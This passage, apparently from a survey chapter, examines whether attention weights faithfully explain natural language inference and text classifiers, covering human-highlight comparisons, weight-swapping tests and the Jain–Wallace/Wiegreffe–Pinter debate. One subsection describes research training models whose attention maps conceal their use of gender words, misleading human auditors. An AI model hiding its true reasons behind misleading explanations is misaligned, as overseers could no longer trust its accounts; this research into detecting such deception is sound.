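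Thorne and colleagues ran two other explanation methods on the same model. LIME deletes words from the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that approximates the classifier on similar inputs. The simple model's coefficients show which words mattered. Anchors replaces words and looks for a small set that, when left in place, keeps the prediction the same. The researchers also trained a tagger on the highlights to see how well a network could predict them with direct supervision.

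They suspected that ordinary attention was too spread out to resemble human highlights, and added three penalties to the training loss. For premise weights aᵖ and hypothesis weights aʰ, the penalties for one pair are

R₁ = H(aᵖ) + H(aʰ), with H(a) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

R₂ = (max aᵖ − z)² + (max aʰ − 1)²

R₃ = (min aᵖ)² + (min aʰ)²

where z is 0 for neutral pairs and 1 for the others. R₁ is the entropy, which is large when the weights are even. Four weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while one weight of 0.97 and three of 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. R₂ pushes the largest weight in each sentence towards 1, so that at least one word stands out, and R₃ pushes the smallest weight towards 0. The z in R₂ builds in the e-SNLI rule that neutral pairs have no highlights in the premise. Since the weights must still sum to one, R₂ can only flatten the premise weights of a neutral pair, which is the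 opposite of what R₁ does.

The table gives the F1 scores in percent and the run times. The scores in the first row are for selecting every word. They follow from a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of words that people highlighted, which was 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis.

| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting every word | about 31 | about 52 | – |
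| Plain attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with all three penalties | 22.2 | 57.8 | – |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Supervised tagger | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

Plain attention scored lower than selecting every word. In the premise, its precision was 20.0%, barely above the 18.5% that random selection would give. In the hypothesis, its precision was 46.7%, but it found only 34.9% of the highlighted words. The penalties helped in the hypothesis mainly by raising this recall to 63.0%. They did little for the premise, and the entropy penalty alone lowered the premise score to 16.1. Although the penalties need no highlights in training, Thorne and colleagues used highlights from the development set to choose among the trained models.

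LIME's result for the premise is the most informative because LIME explained the same model. Deleting the words that people had highlighted often changed that model's output, so its answers did depend on sensible premise words, but the attention weights did not show this. The model's design may be partly responsible. In the published formula, the classifier receives only the last LSTM state of each sentence, multiplied by the attention weight at that position. If the program follows the formula, the weights on all the other words affect the answer only through the normalization.

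The tagger's high scores also need some caution, because it favoured words that are common in highlights generally, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", and often missed the words that decided the label of a particular pair.

### Attention against word similarity

In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2021) asked whether a simple rule could match the highlights better than attention does. Their model encodes each sentence with a bidirectional LSTM and compares every word with a vector for the whole other sentence, which gives one attention weight per word. They tested it on the entailment pairs of e-SNLI.

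For each word, the rule adds up its similarity to all the words in the other sentence, using ready-made word vectors and leaving out stop words such as "the" and "is". It then rescales the totals in each sentence to between 0 and 1. The resulting similarity map uses no trained inference model.

Comparing a map's continuous scores with people's yes-or-no highlights requires a cut-off above which a word counts as selected. A ROC curve covers every cut-off, plotting the share of highlighted words selected against the share of other words selected by mistake. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random highlighted word scores higher than a random word without a highlight. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

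The similarity map matched the human highlights well on this test. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot then used the similarity map as the reference and measured how well the human highlights and the attention weights each agreed with it. This required a cut-off for the similarity map, and they tried many values.

| Cut-off for the similarity map | AUC of human highlights | AUC of attention |
|---|---|---|
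| 0.4 | 0.380 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.522 |
| 0.6 | 0.636 | 0.527 |
| 0.7 | 0.648 | 0.557 |
| 0.8 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.555 |

The similarity map agreed with the human highlights better than attention did at 85% of the cut-offs. At cut-offs of 0.5 and above, attention was only slightly better than chance. Much of its weight fell on determiners, punctuation and other tokens that carry little information.

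Over all words, the similarity scores and the human highlights had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 and a Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranking, of 0.44. Within single sentences, the correlations varied widely and were often not significant, partly because the sentences are short. In a ten-word sentence, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

Leaving out stop words gives the similarity map an advantage in this comparison even before it measures similarity, because about 73% of the highlighted words in the test set were verbs, nouns or adjectives. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot did not report how attention would do with the same filter.

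### Labels that don't need the premise

An attention map may match human highlights poorly either because it is unfaithful to the model or because the model uses different words than people would. The second cause is quite plausible on SNLI.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI pairs correctly, about twice what guessing would achieve, and 53.9% and 52.3% of pairs in the two MNLI test sets. The workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for each label. For example, to contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she was "not taking money" for them. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" are common in contradictions, "friends" in neutral hypotheses, and "outdoors" in entailments.

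Later studies still find these artifacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% accuracy for a BERT classifier that sees only SNLI hypotheses. The same classifier reached 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, so replacing the crowd workers with a language model did not remove the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction.

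If a model labels the napping child a contradiction because hypotheses about sleep usually are contradictions, a faithful map should highlight "nap" and nothing in the premise. An annotator would also highlight "playing", so the faithful map would score lower for omitting it. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot welcomed such artifacts because they separate faithfulness from plausibility. Camburu and colleagues also measured this gap, by training one network to predict labels from hypotheses and another to write explanations from them. On the same 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second network's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100.

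Artifacts can't explain everything, however. LIME found the premise words in the same model whose attention missed them.

### Attention in transformers

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, measured attention from [CLS] to the other tokens in BERT's last layer. For a BERT model with standard training on SNLI, they compared the words with attention above a threshold to the words people gave as reasons. On a scale of 100, the F1 score was 49.8 in the hypothesis and 0.03 in the premise. The model must still have used the premise for many pairs, because it labeled 89.8% of the test pairs correctly, while BERT reaches only about 72% from the hypothesis alone. [CLS] can get information about the premise from the hypothesis words, whose vectors already contain it by the last layer.

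Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, tested both plausibility and faithfulness on three open language models from 2023 and 2024. For each of 300 test pairs from e-SNLI, they selected as many words as the annotators had highlighted. Random selection had an F1 score of 26.5. Before any training on the task, attention scored 36.3 in Mistral-7B, 31.7 in Llama-2-7B and 28.7 in Llama-3-8B. Selection by the size of the gradient at each input word scored 46.5, 34.9 and 41.4, respectively.

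They then masked the selected words and counted how often the model's label changed. Before fine-tuning, this test was almost useless for Mistral and Llama-2, which almost always gave the same label, even when the entire input was masked. The results made more sense after fine-tuning on e-SNLI. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed.

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
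|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Words with the most attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Words with the largest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Words highlighted by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Masking the words that people highlighted changed the label at least as often as masking the words picked by any automatic method. These models evidently relied on many of the words that people consider important, so for the two Llama models the poor match between attention and highlights counts against attention as an explanation. Attention did considerably better in Mistral. However, some of the changed labels may be correct for the masked text. For example, masking "ten" in "There are ten children playing" removes the contradiction with a premise about five children.

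More recent results on other tasks are mixed. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) compared BERT's last-layer attention, averaged over heads, with the words people chose as reasons. Attention had an F1 score of 0.327 for film reviews and 0.362 for hate speech, compared with 0.258 and 0.293 for random selection. For ungrammatical sentences it scored 0.353, below the 0.387 of random selection. LIME, which had clearly beaten attention in Thorne and colleagues' test, was slightly better than attention on the reviews and worse on the other two tasks.

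Mihaila also trained a small network to predict the human choices from 24 numbers per token: the attention from [CLS] to the token and back in each of the 12 heads. The network scored 0.398, 0.468 and 0.473 when trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third. The separate heads evidently contain information about which words people would choose that is lost when the heads are averaged. But the network learned to imitate annotators, and Mihaila did not test whether the words it selects are the ones BERT relied on.

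### Training attention to match people

A more direct way to make attention plausible is to train it on the highlights. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to make attention more plausible in LSTM models: an entropy penalty, supervision by human highlights, and supervision by a map based on word similarity or word frequency. All three could work, but too strong an entropy penalty had the opposite effect. For one entailment pair about children on a rug, it left weight on only "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. Supervision by highlights lowered accuracy on e-SNLI, which the researchers attribute to annotators being told to skip repeated words. Stacking more LSTM layers made attention less plausible with every method, and the researchers doubted that transformers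 would do better.

Stacey and colleagues had more success with BERT. For each pair they defined target weights d, which divide the attention evenly among the words in the human explanation, and added the squared distance from these targets to the loss:

loss = NLI loss + (λ / H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here aₕᵢ is the attention from [CLS] to token i in head h, H is the number of supervised heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Supervising three of the twelve heads in the last layer worked best. The F1 score rose from 0.03 to 56.9 in the premise and from 49.8 to 69.1 in the hypothesis. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on SNLI and by almost a point on MNLI, which the model had not seen in training. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT, so the gain depended on which words received the weight. Supervision had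 some effect on what the model learned, but it changed the attention map a great deal and accuracy only slightly.

The benefit does not carry over reliably to other models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) supervised attention in four small transformers on 14 task versions, including e-SNLI. Average performance improved on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model.

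Attention can also become more plausible without becoming more faithful. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a model's attention to match human highlights in film reviews. The AUC of attention against the highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6. If the model had come to rely much more on the highlighted words, other explanation methods should also have matched the highlights better. Input times gradient stayed at about 51, and a method that traces each word's contribution through the layers went from 57.5 to 57.8. A third method, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, so the training may have had some effect beyond the attention map.

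Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised a single head of BERT and also measured faithfulness. The score for overlap with the human highlights rose from 0.130 to 0.539, but removing the words with the most attention reduced the model's confidence no more than before. This drop in confidence, called comprehensiveness, went from 0.447 to 0.417. The selected words did become better at supporting the label on their own. With only those words as input, the supervised model was slightly more confident than with the full text, whereas ordinary BERT was slightly less confident.

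## Would different attention weights have changed the prediction?

Agreement with human highlights is evidence of plausibility. A more direct test of faithfulness is to change the attention weights in a trained model and see whether its prediction changes. If a model labels a sentence pair a contradiction because most of the weight is on "playing", moving that weight to "the" should affect the prediction. Several groups ran such experiments in 2019, mostly on models that classify a single text, and they disagreed about what the results meant.

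### Attention against gradients and deleted words

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two requirements for attention to be a faithful explanation. Attention weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They tested a simpler model than ESIM. A BiLSTM turns the T words of a text into vectors h₁ to h_T, the attention weights average these vectors, and a single layer with parameters θ turns the average into class probabilities:

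h_α = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

ŷ = softmax(θ h_α)

For SNLI, the model computes one set of weights over the premise words, using a vector for the hypothesis as the query. Jain and Wallace also trained a version without the BiLSTM, in which each vector hₜ depends only on word t. They called this the averaging encoder.

They measured the importance of a word in two ways. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with the word's input vector while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the total variation distance (TVD) between the outputs with and without the word. The TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the TVD is 0.2.

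Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the same words. It is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A text of 14 words, the average length in SNLI, has 91 pairs. A τ of 0.4 then means that about 64 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and about 27 are in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for SNLI and two of the other datasets, with ranges over the classes.

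| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |

The averaging encoder has an advantage in this comparison. Write d for the gradient of the output with respect to h_α. The gradient at input word t is then

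Σₛ αₛ d · ∂hₛ/∂xₜ

In the averaging encoder, word t affects only its own vector, so the sum reduces to αₜ d · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ. The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so some correlation between the two is automatic. In a BiLSTM, every word affects every vector, so a word with a tiny weight can still have a large gradient through its neighbours' vectors.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words, whose ranking is more or less random, could lower τ. They replied that this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet those two measures usually agreed with each other much better than with attention. The one exception was SNLI, the only inference dataset in the study, where they agreed no better with each other than with attention. The reply therefore fails for SNLI, and a correlation of about 0.4 there can't count against attention in particular.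 The SNLI results are also uncertain because the texts are short. With 14 words, τ has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level, and attention's correlation with the gradient was significant for only 46% to 57% of the test pairs.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test their second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors hₜ of a trained model and replaced only the attention weights. In the permutation test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even for texts where one word had most of the weight. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

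They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the model's own but gave nearly the same output. To measure the difference between two sets of weights, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

Here m is the average of α and α′, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ). The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. For a text with original weights α̂, the search looks for k alternatives α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾ that maximize

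Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ(α⁽ⁱ⁾), ŷ(α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

The second sum keeps the alternatives different from one another. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering.

For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. In an example from SNLI, the premise describes a man holding his bike outside an ice cream shop, and the hypothesis is "a man is running on foot". The alternative weights changed the output by only 0.002.

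Unlike in the other tasks, changing the weights usually did change the output when a model judged from hospital discharge summaries that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in these summaries are such strong evidence that the prediction depends on giving them weight.

### Why alternatives are easy to find

Counting the free weights partly explains why different attention weights can give the same prediction. A text with T words has T − 1 free attention weights, because the weights must sum to one. A prediction over three labels has two free probabilities for the same reason. Matching the prediction exactly therefore imposes two constraints on the T − 1 weights. An SNLI text with 14 words has 13 free weights, so the two constraints leave 11 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction.

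The formula ŷ = softmax(θ h_α) implies that for any premise, however long, some set of attention weights with at most three above zero gives exactly the model's prediction. The three label probabilities stay the same if two differences between label scores stay the same. Each difference is a weighted average of fixed numbers, one per word, so keeping both differences the same and requiring the weights to sum to one gives three linear equations. The model's own weights are a non-negative solution, and whenever such a solution exists, there is also one with at most three weights above zero.

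The weights cannot be negative, though, which limits what other weights could give the same prediction. Suppose a model with two classes uses the weighted average of three word scores, 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an average of 2.8. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 also give 2.8, but the second word now has the most weight. If all the weight is on the first word, the average is 4, and no other weights give that average. The diabetes summaries are probably like this last case, with a few words scoring far higher than the rest.

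The BiLSTM makes it even easier to find different weights that give the same prediction. If it spreads the same information over all positions, the vectors hₜ are nearly alike and almost any weights give the same average. Bastings and Filippova cite Mohankumar and colleagues, who observed this similarity between LSTM states and trained the LSTM to make its states more diverse. Removing highly weighted states then changed the decision more easily.

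### Removing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith set weights to zero, so they did not have to search a large space of alternatives. After each removal, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the average vector would shrink towards zero, unlike the vectors the classifier was trained on.

Besides removing weights in ranked order, Serrano and Smith compared removing only the largest weight with removing a randomly chosen one. The result mildly favoured attention. Removing the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one, and in most exceptions the two weights were almost equal. But the decision rarely changed. In models that attend to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84%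 to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset. For another 8% to 12%, removing the largest weight changed the decision but removing the random one did not. They were surprised that so few decisions changed, because these models typically divide their final attention among ten sentences or fewer.

Repetition in the texts partly explains this. If three sentences of a question each show clearly that the topic is sports, deleting any one of them doesn't change the prediction, but a large weight on that sentence is still reasonable. Leave-one-out scores understate the importance of such sentences for the same reason.

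Serrano and Smith also varied how much surrounding text the encoder combines with each word. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to remove a large share of the words, starting with those given the most attention, before the decision changed. With a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with only its two neighbours on either side, the decision changed much sooner. Without any encoder it changed sooner still, and ranking words by attention did about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder, and suggests that attention weights are a much better guide to which words affect the decision when each position still represents a single word.

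### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, so the weights cannot be set independently of the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights for each text individually, so they never showed that any trained model would produce those weights.

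Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one, writing that "existence does not entail exclusivity". In the example above, many different weights give an average of 2.8, but the model used one particular set to compute it. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that a model's attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights, and that a text can contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction. When it does, they argued, a good explanation should show all of them.

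The disagreement depends partly on what a heat map is meant to show. A reader who sees "waste" highlighted will usually conclude that the prediction would have been different if the model hadn't emphasized that word. The alternative weights show that this conclusion is wrong, whether or not a trained model could produce them. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that the model gave "waste" the most weight when it computed its answer.

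Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for deciding when attention can be trusted. They first fixed every weight at 1/T, where T is the number of tokens, and retrained the model to see whether a task needs attention at all. On AG News, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped this dataset and the sports posts from further tests. On SST, which contains sentences from film reviews, it fell from 0.831 to 0.822, which they considered borderline.

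They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. On SST the weights hardly changed. For patients without diabetes the weights varied widely, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different alternative weights for the same patients less impressive.

To find out whether the weights contain useful information about words, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The network had to average its word vectors with the weights supplied. They also trained an adversarial LSTM, which had to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention. For the adversary a and the base model b, the loss is

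TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

A larger λ rewards greater differences in attention. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method produces a single model whose parameters must work for all texts. The table gives F1 scores for the tests with uniform and supplied weights.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
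| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned by itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. On Diabetes, it scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights and 0.503 with the adversary's.

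The adversarial weights may have worked poorly on Diabetes because the adversary was itself a poor classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from a model with λ = 0.001, whose own F1 score on Diabetes had dropped to 0.690. On IMDb, the adversary still scored 0.905 at the same setting, but the simple network's score fell from 0.905 to 0.700 when it used the adversary's weights. This is better evidence that the original weights contain something the adversarial ones lack. Even so, the test can show only that the original weights are useful to another model, not that the LSTM's own answer depended on the words with the most weight.

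The adversarial training results also partly supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, one adversary's attention had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was 0.906. On SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter could increase the difference in attention with little change in predictions. Trained models can therefore have quite different attention and nearly the same predictions, although for the same change in output, their attention differed much less from the original than Jain and Wallace's alternative weights did. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful explanation.

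### Does the argument apply to sentence pairs?

Neither side had tested a model like ESIM. Jain and Wallace included SNLI but excluded models in which each sentence attends to the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only two-class tasks with a single text, and left natural language inference to future work.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argued that the type of task explains the conflicting results. When a model classifies a single text, the weight of a word depends on its vector hᵢ and a query that is the same for every text. The researchers compared such a weight to a gate, which only scales the word's signal. In a task with two sentences, the weights on one sentence also depend on the other, so the same premise gets different weights with different hypotheses.

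They replaced the learned attention weights with uniform or shuffled ones. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent for two inference datasets and IMDb.

| Attention weights | SNLI | MNLI | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 75.7 | 61.1 | 90.7 |
| Uniform in training and testing | 33.9 | 34.5 | 89.9 |
| Uniform in testing only | 32.8 | 32.4 | 84.4 |
| Shuffled in testing | 34.7 | 33.5 | 85.6 |

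On SNLI, uniform weights lowered the model's score by 41.8 points, to chance level. On IMDb, they lowered it by less than one point if the model was trained with them. The results for question answering and translation resembled those for SNLI. One translation model's BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9 when it had uniform weights in both training and testing, and to 1.9 when it had them only in testing.

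The design of Vashishth and colleagues' model makes its collapse on SNLI inevitable, although they took the collapse as evidence that attention is essential to inference and reflects the reasons for a prediction. According to the published equations, separate recurrent networks encode the premise and the hypothesis, and the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise vectors. The hypothesis can therefore affect the answer only by changing the weights. Uniform weights remove all information about the hypothesis, and the premise alone gives almost no clue to the answer because the SNLI workers wrote one hypothesis for each label from the same caption.

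Models with a different design can depend much less on attention. Bowman and colleagues' LSTM, which had no attention, was slightly more accurate on SNLI than this model with attention. Vashishth and colleagues also tested a version based on Rocktäschel and colleagues' design, and its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.9% with uniform weights. Yet Rocktäschel and colleagues' own system lost less than three points without attention, because information about both sentences could bypass the attention step. ESIM also lost little accuracy when its designers removed attention in one direction.

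The experiment shows that an inference model can depend heavily on its attention weights, but not that the words with the most weight are the reasons for the answer. If the hypothesis can reach the classifier only through the weights, the model has to predict "contradiction" by giving weight to a premise position whose vector leads to that label. After a recurrent encoder, that position could be a full stop. Thorne and colleagues' LSTM, whose attention picked out premise words hardly better than chance, illustrates the risk.

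Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. The judges saw 100 texts with original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for both IMDb and bAbI (simple questions about short stories). The original weights mostly made sense to them on both tasks. Shuffling the weights lowered the share of correct predictions from 91% to 84% on IMDb and from 98% to 24% on bAbI. Here too, the sentence-pair model, bAbI's, depended far more on its weights. However, the relevance ratings measure plausibility, and the study did not collect any for NLI.

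Shuffling BERT's attention weights in more and more layers greatly reduced accuracy, even on tasks with a single input text. BERT moves information between positions only through self-attention, so shuffling the weights does far more damage than disabling individual heads and reveals little about any particular attention map.

### Training attention to mislead

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) shared some of Wiegreffe and Pinter's doubts about the adversarial search. They wrote that it is not surprising for several sets of weights to give the same prediction when so many are possible, and that nobody would rely on weights the model never produces. They therefore trained models whose actual attention weights were misleading.

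They marked certain words as impermissible, for example "he", "she" and "Ms." in short biographies, and added a penalty to the training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢ mᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 for an impermissible word and 0 for any other. If half of the attention is on impermissible words, the penalty is 0.69λ, and it approaches zero as their weight does. Nothing in the loss discourages the model from using these words in some other way.

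One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM with ordinary training placed 50.3% of its attention on words that reveal gender and was 96.4% accurate. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% and accuracy did not change. A model given text without the gender words was only 93.3% accurate, so the penalized model was evidently still using them.

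This is clearer in a simpler task, where Pruthi and colleagues labelled biographies as male or female by their pronouns alone. With the penalty, the BiLSTM gave the pronouns almost no attention and still labelled every test biography correctly. Without the pronouns, its accuracy was only 63.3%. When the researchers set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero after training, the BiLSTM was still more than 99% accurate, because it had already copied the pronouns' information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A model without an encoder could not copy information between words. It had instead compensated for the small weights by making the pronouns' vectors larger, so its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test.

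Pruthi and colleagues showed heat maps for the surgeon task to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They gave the manipulated maps an average trust rating of 2.67 out of 4, close to the 3.00 for ordinary maps. Maps from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method received 1.00, because most put all the weight on a single uninformative word.

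The manipulation did not always succeed. When the models had to judge a film review while giving it hardly any attention, the BiLSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, although BERT stayed above 90%. With ordinary training, attention did point to the gender words that the model was using. Pruthi and colleagues' results therefore count most against using attention in audits, where the developer may have a reason to hide something, and are weaker evidence about models that nobody has trained to mislead.

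### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova thought much of this debate had started from the wrong method. Most of the studies were meant to give a faithful account of which input words mattered. Saliency methods suit this goal because they typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. Researchers even used gradients to judge attention, so Bastings and Filippova asked why they didn't simply use the gradients.

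They also dismissed convenience as a reason to use attention. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Leave-one-out is slower, since a text of n words requires n + 1 runs of the model, but it directly measures how removing a word changes the prediction.

Saliency methods have weaknesses too, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledged. A text with a word deleted may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Like other heat maps, saliency scores don't show how words work together. Jain and Wallace's SNLI result raises another problem, specific to inference. If gradients and leave-one-out scores often rank the words of a premise differently, a developer who stops using attention as an explanation still has to choose between them and justify the choice.

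Bastings and Filippova also report a more radical objection by Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation at all. They say that a causal explanation requires being able to change the supposed cause while keeping everything else the same, and that this is impossible with attention in a deep network. This seems too strict for the models in the 2019 debate. Jain and Wallace changed the weights without changing the word vectors, so anything that changed afterwards was an effect of the new weights. The objection is stronger for transformers, because new weights in one layer change the vectors that the next layer uses to compute its own weights.

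### Later tests on translation and language models

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) supports attention as an explanation, but it measures something different from the earlier tests. The researchers used eight methods to map how strongly each source word influenced each word of a translation in large trained models, the teachers. They then built each map into the attention of a smaller student model and measured how much its translations improved, reasoning that a good explanation of the teacher should help the student.

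For German to English, the student scored 25.8 BLEU without a map. Multiplying the student's attention scores by the map gave the best results. With this method and maps from the teacher Marian-MT, the student scored 45.8 using the teacher's attention, 33.8 using plain gradients and 29.1 using GradientSHAP, the weakest method. Only Value Zeroing matched attention. It removes one word's content vector and measures how much another word's representation changes.

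Gains of 20 BLEU points are possible only because the maps reveal part of the correct translation. The researchers computed the maps from the source sentence and its correct translation, and gave them to the student during testing too, so a map can reveal which source word comes next in the translation. The scores measure how much of this information a student can extract, so they can't be read as ordinary translation quality. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0, which does show that the content of the maps mattered.

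In a variant closer to a test of faithfulness, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. Attention again did best for German, raising the score from 54.6 to 75.4, compared with 74.2 for Value Zeroing and 66.6 for plain gradients. But a map can help the student without showing what caused the teacher's output. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained another transformer to predict each method's maps. The methods that helped the student most were those whose three highest-scoring source words this transformer predicted best. Attention may therefore have an advantage because transformers easily produce that kind of pattern. The comparison was also uneven, since the attention maps averaged all the teacher's layers, while most of the gradient methods used only the first.

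The results for attention were less stable than those for Value Zeroing. With maps from a larger teacher, mBART, attention raised the German score from 26.1 to 39.0 when the student multiplied its attention by the map, but slightly lowered the score under the three other ways of combining them. Value Zeroing reached 51.4. For every word of the translation, mBART's attention put much of its weight on the last source token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Adding any of the maps to the student's cross-attention, where a word alignment would seem to belong, rarely helped and often did harm. The researchers suspect that a fixed map becomes misleading once the student's translation departs from the correct one.

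Work on generative language models has returned to direct interventions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) intervenes on GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2 models, confirms that the intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, and then checks whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without that confirmation, an unchanged output could mean either that the attention was irrelevant or that the intervention failed to move it.

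*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares attention in several language models with the effects of removing parts of the input. Average attention was very similar from model to model, with squared correlations between 0.75 and 0.98. Removing parts of the input changed the models' outputs by similar amounts but often in different directions. Two models can thus attend to the same words and use them differently, as ESIM-50 and ESIM-300 did with "John" and "Mary". The method of summarizing attention also mattered, since attention rollout, which combines the maps of successive layers and allows for residual connections, was almost uncorrelated with the plain average.

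## Do single heads in BERT follow grammatical relations?

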